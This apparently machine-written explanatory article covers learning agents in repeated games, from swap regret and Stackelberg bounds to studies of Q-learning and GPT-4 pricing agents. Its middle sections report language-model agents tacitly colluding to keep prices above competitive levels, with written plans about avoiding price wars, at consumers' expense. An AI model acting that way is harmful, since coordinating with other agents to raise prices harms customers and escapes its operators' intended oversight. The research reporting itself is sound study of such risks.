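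Swap regret detects the problem. It measures how much more the learner could have earned by choosing a replacement for each action and making that replacement every time. In the example, replacing right with middle would have earned the learner 450 more points, because it played right only when the optimizer was playing bottom.

Deng and colleagues prove that no optimizer can average more than the Stackelberg value against a learner whose average swap regret goes to zero. Across the rounds where the learner plays a given action, that action must be close to a best response to the optimizer's average play, so the optimizer can't earn much more in those rounds than by committing to that average. Conversely, *Strategizing against Learners in Bayesian Games* (2022) shows that for any learner without low swap regret, some game lets an optimizer earn substantially more than the Stackelberg value.

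Ordinary low regret is enough in zero-sum games and in games where the learner has only two actions. With several learners, the optimizer can do worse than the Stackelberg value. *Playing against no-regret players* (2022) shows this with an example of one optimizer and two learners.

### Pricing algorithms

Economists have studied learning agents in simulated markets, where firms repeatedly set prices and customers favour the cheaper seller. The competitive price is the Nash equilibrium of a single round. As in the prisoner's dilemma, the firms would all earn more if they all kept prices high, but each can gain in the short term by undercutting the others.

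*Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) found that Q-learning agents consistently learned to charge more than the competitive price without communicating. If one agent cut its price, the others punished it for a while and then gradually returned to high prices, a pattern that resembles tit-for-tat. The result held when firms had different costs or demand, when the number of firms changed, and when the market was uncertain.

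Other researchers question how far these results apply to real markets. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, summarize two objections, that these algorithms need long and costly training and that competitors can easily exploit them. According to *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026), later studies also found that the high prices depend on how the algorithms explore, how they are tuned and whether the firms use the same algorithm.

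Bichler and colleagues paired seven standard learning algorithms in a market where the cheaper seller wins every customer. After 10 million periods, prices were at or near the competitive level in 25 of the 28 pairings. The clearest exception was the pairing of two UCB agents, which favour options whose value is still uncertain and kept prices close to the maximum. PPO maximises long-term reward, yet it reached competitive prices in five of its seven pairings, so a long-term objective isn't enough to produce high prices.

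This shows that high prices aren't a general result of learning, but it doesn't refute Calvano and colleagues, because the seven algorithms didn't include Q-learning and the market had stronger price competition. The type of regret matters too. In this market, two learners without swap regret must end up with near-competitive profits, but ordinary no-regret learners could in theory sustain high prices through a coarse correlated equilibrium.

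### Language models as pricing agents

Language models do not need the long training period. Fish and colleagues let two GPT-4 agents set prices for 300 periods and told each one only to maximise long-term profit. They ran 21 simulations with each of two prompts, and both prompts led to prices above the competitive level. With the prompt that stressed profit, the firms together earned nearly as much as a monopolist would. Prices were lower with the other prompt, which included a statement that undercutting a competitor usually increases sales.

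The agents matched each other's price cuts and increases, and their written plans mentioned avoiding price wars. To test whether these plans affected prices, Fish and colleagues rewound the simulations and replaced an agent's plan with a sentence about avoiding a price war. The agent then set substantially higher prices. A 2026 revision of the paper reports similar results with GPT-5.2. *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024) studied another kind of market, where firms sell several products and choose quantities, and found that language-model agents divided the market between them.

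In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) found that differences between firms weaken collusion. Identical agents raised prices to 22% above the competitive level. The increase fell to 10% when one agent was more patient than the other, and to 7% when one had more data. Adding more agents or pairing a language model with a Q-learner also broke up the collusion, but pairing a larger model with a smaller one did not. Fish and colleagues, by contrast, report that their results hold when firms use different pricing agents, so collusion probably depends on which agents are paired.

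The information an agent receives may matter even more. Bichler and colleagues compared two ways of using a language model:

- One agent saw the full price history, including its rival's prices, and set a new price every period. Two such agents kept prices high even when the cheaper seller won every customer, leaving consumers with 15% of the total gains from trade.
- The other saw only a summary of its own results and updated its pricing plan every 25 or 50 periods. Two of these agents moved to near-competitive prices, and consumers kept 95%.

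In a market with less intense price competition, hiding the rival's price roughly halved the excess over the competitive price, and so did summarizing the history. Changing only the output, from a single price to a set of probabilities, had little effect. Bichler and colleagues ran each version five times, and results varied widely, so the sizes of these effects are uncertain.

Against four standard algorithms that learned more slowly, the second type of agent earned 71% to 72% of the total profit over 2,000 periods, mainly by undercutting them while they were still exploring high prices. The first type faced a tougher opponent, a learner that could calculate what every possible price would have earned. In a single 300-period run, that learner stayed just below the language model's price and took 71% of the profit.

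When the two types met, one often kept its price high while the other undercut it slightly. These were also single runs. Bichler and colleagues don't claim that such patterns are equilibria, because a firm might have earned more by deviating.

### Behaviour under each objective

The training objective alone doesn't determine how an agent behaves. The table shows what each objective tends to produce when others are also learning.

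| Behaviour | Training objective | Conditions that favour it |
|---|---|---|
| Opportunism | Best response to a policy or learning rule | The other player is fixed, slow or predictable, and retaliates weakly or not at all |
| Caution | Best worst-case payoff | The agent counts on nothing from its partner, so in the prisoner's dilemma it always defects |
| Cooperation | Best response to partners that reciprocate, or shaping by both agents | Players meet repeatedly, value future payoffs and can respond to each other's actions |
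| Tacit collusion | Long-term profit | A few similar firms can see and respond to each other's prices |

The table has no separate row for equilibrium training because cooperation and constant defection can both be equilibria of the same repeated game. Which equilibrium training reaches depends on the starting policies, the learning rule and the other agents in training.

Cooperation and tacit collusion depend on the same kind of reciprocity, but in a market, customers pay for the firms' cooperation through higher prices. A method that helps agents cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma could therefore also help sellers keep prices high. Hiding rivals' actions to prevent collusion could also make useful cooperation harder to learn.
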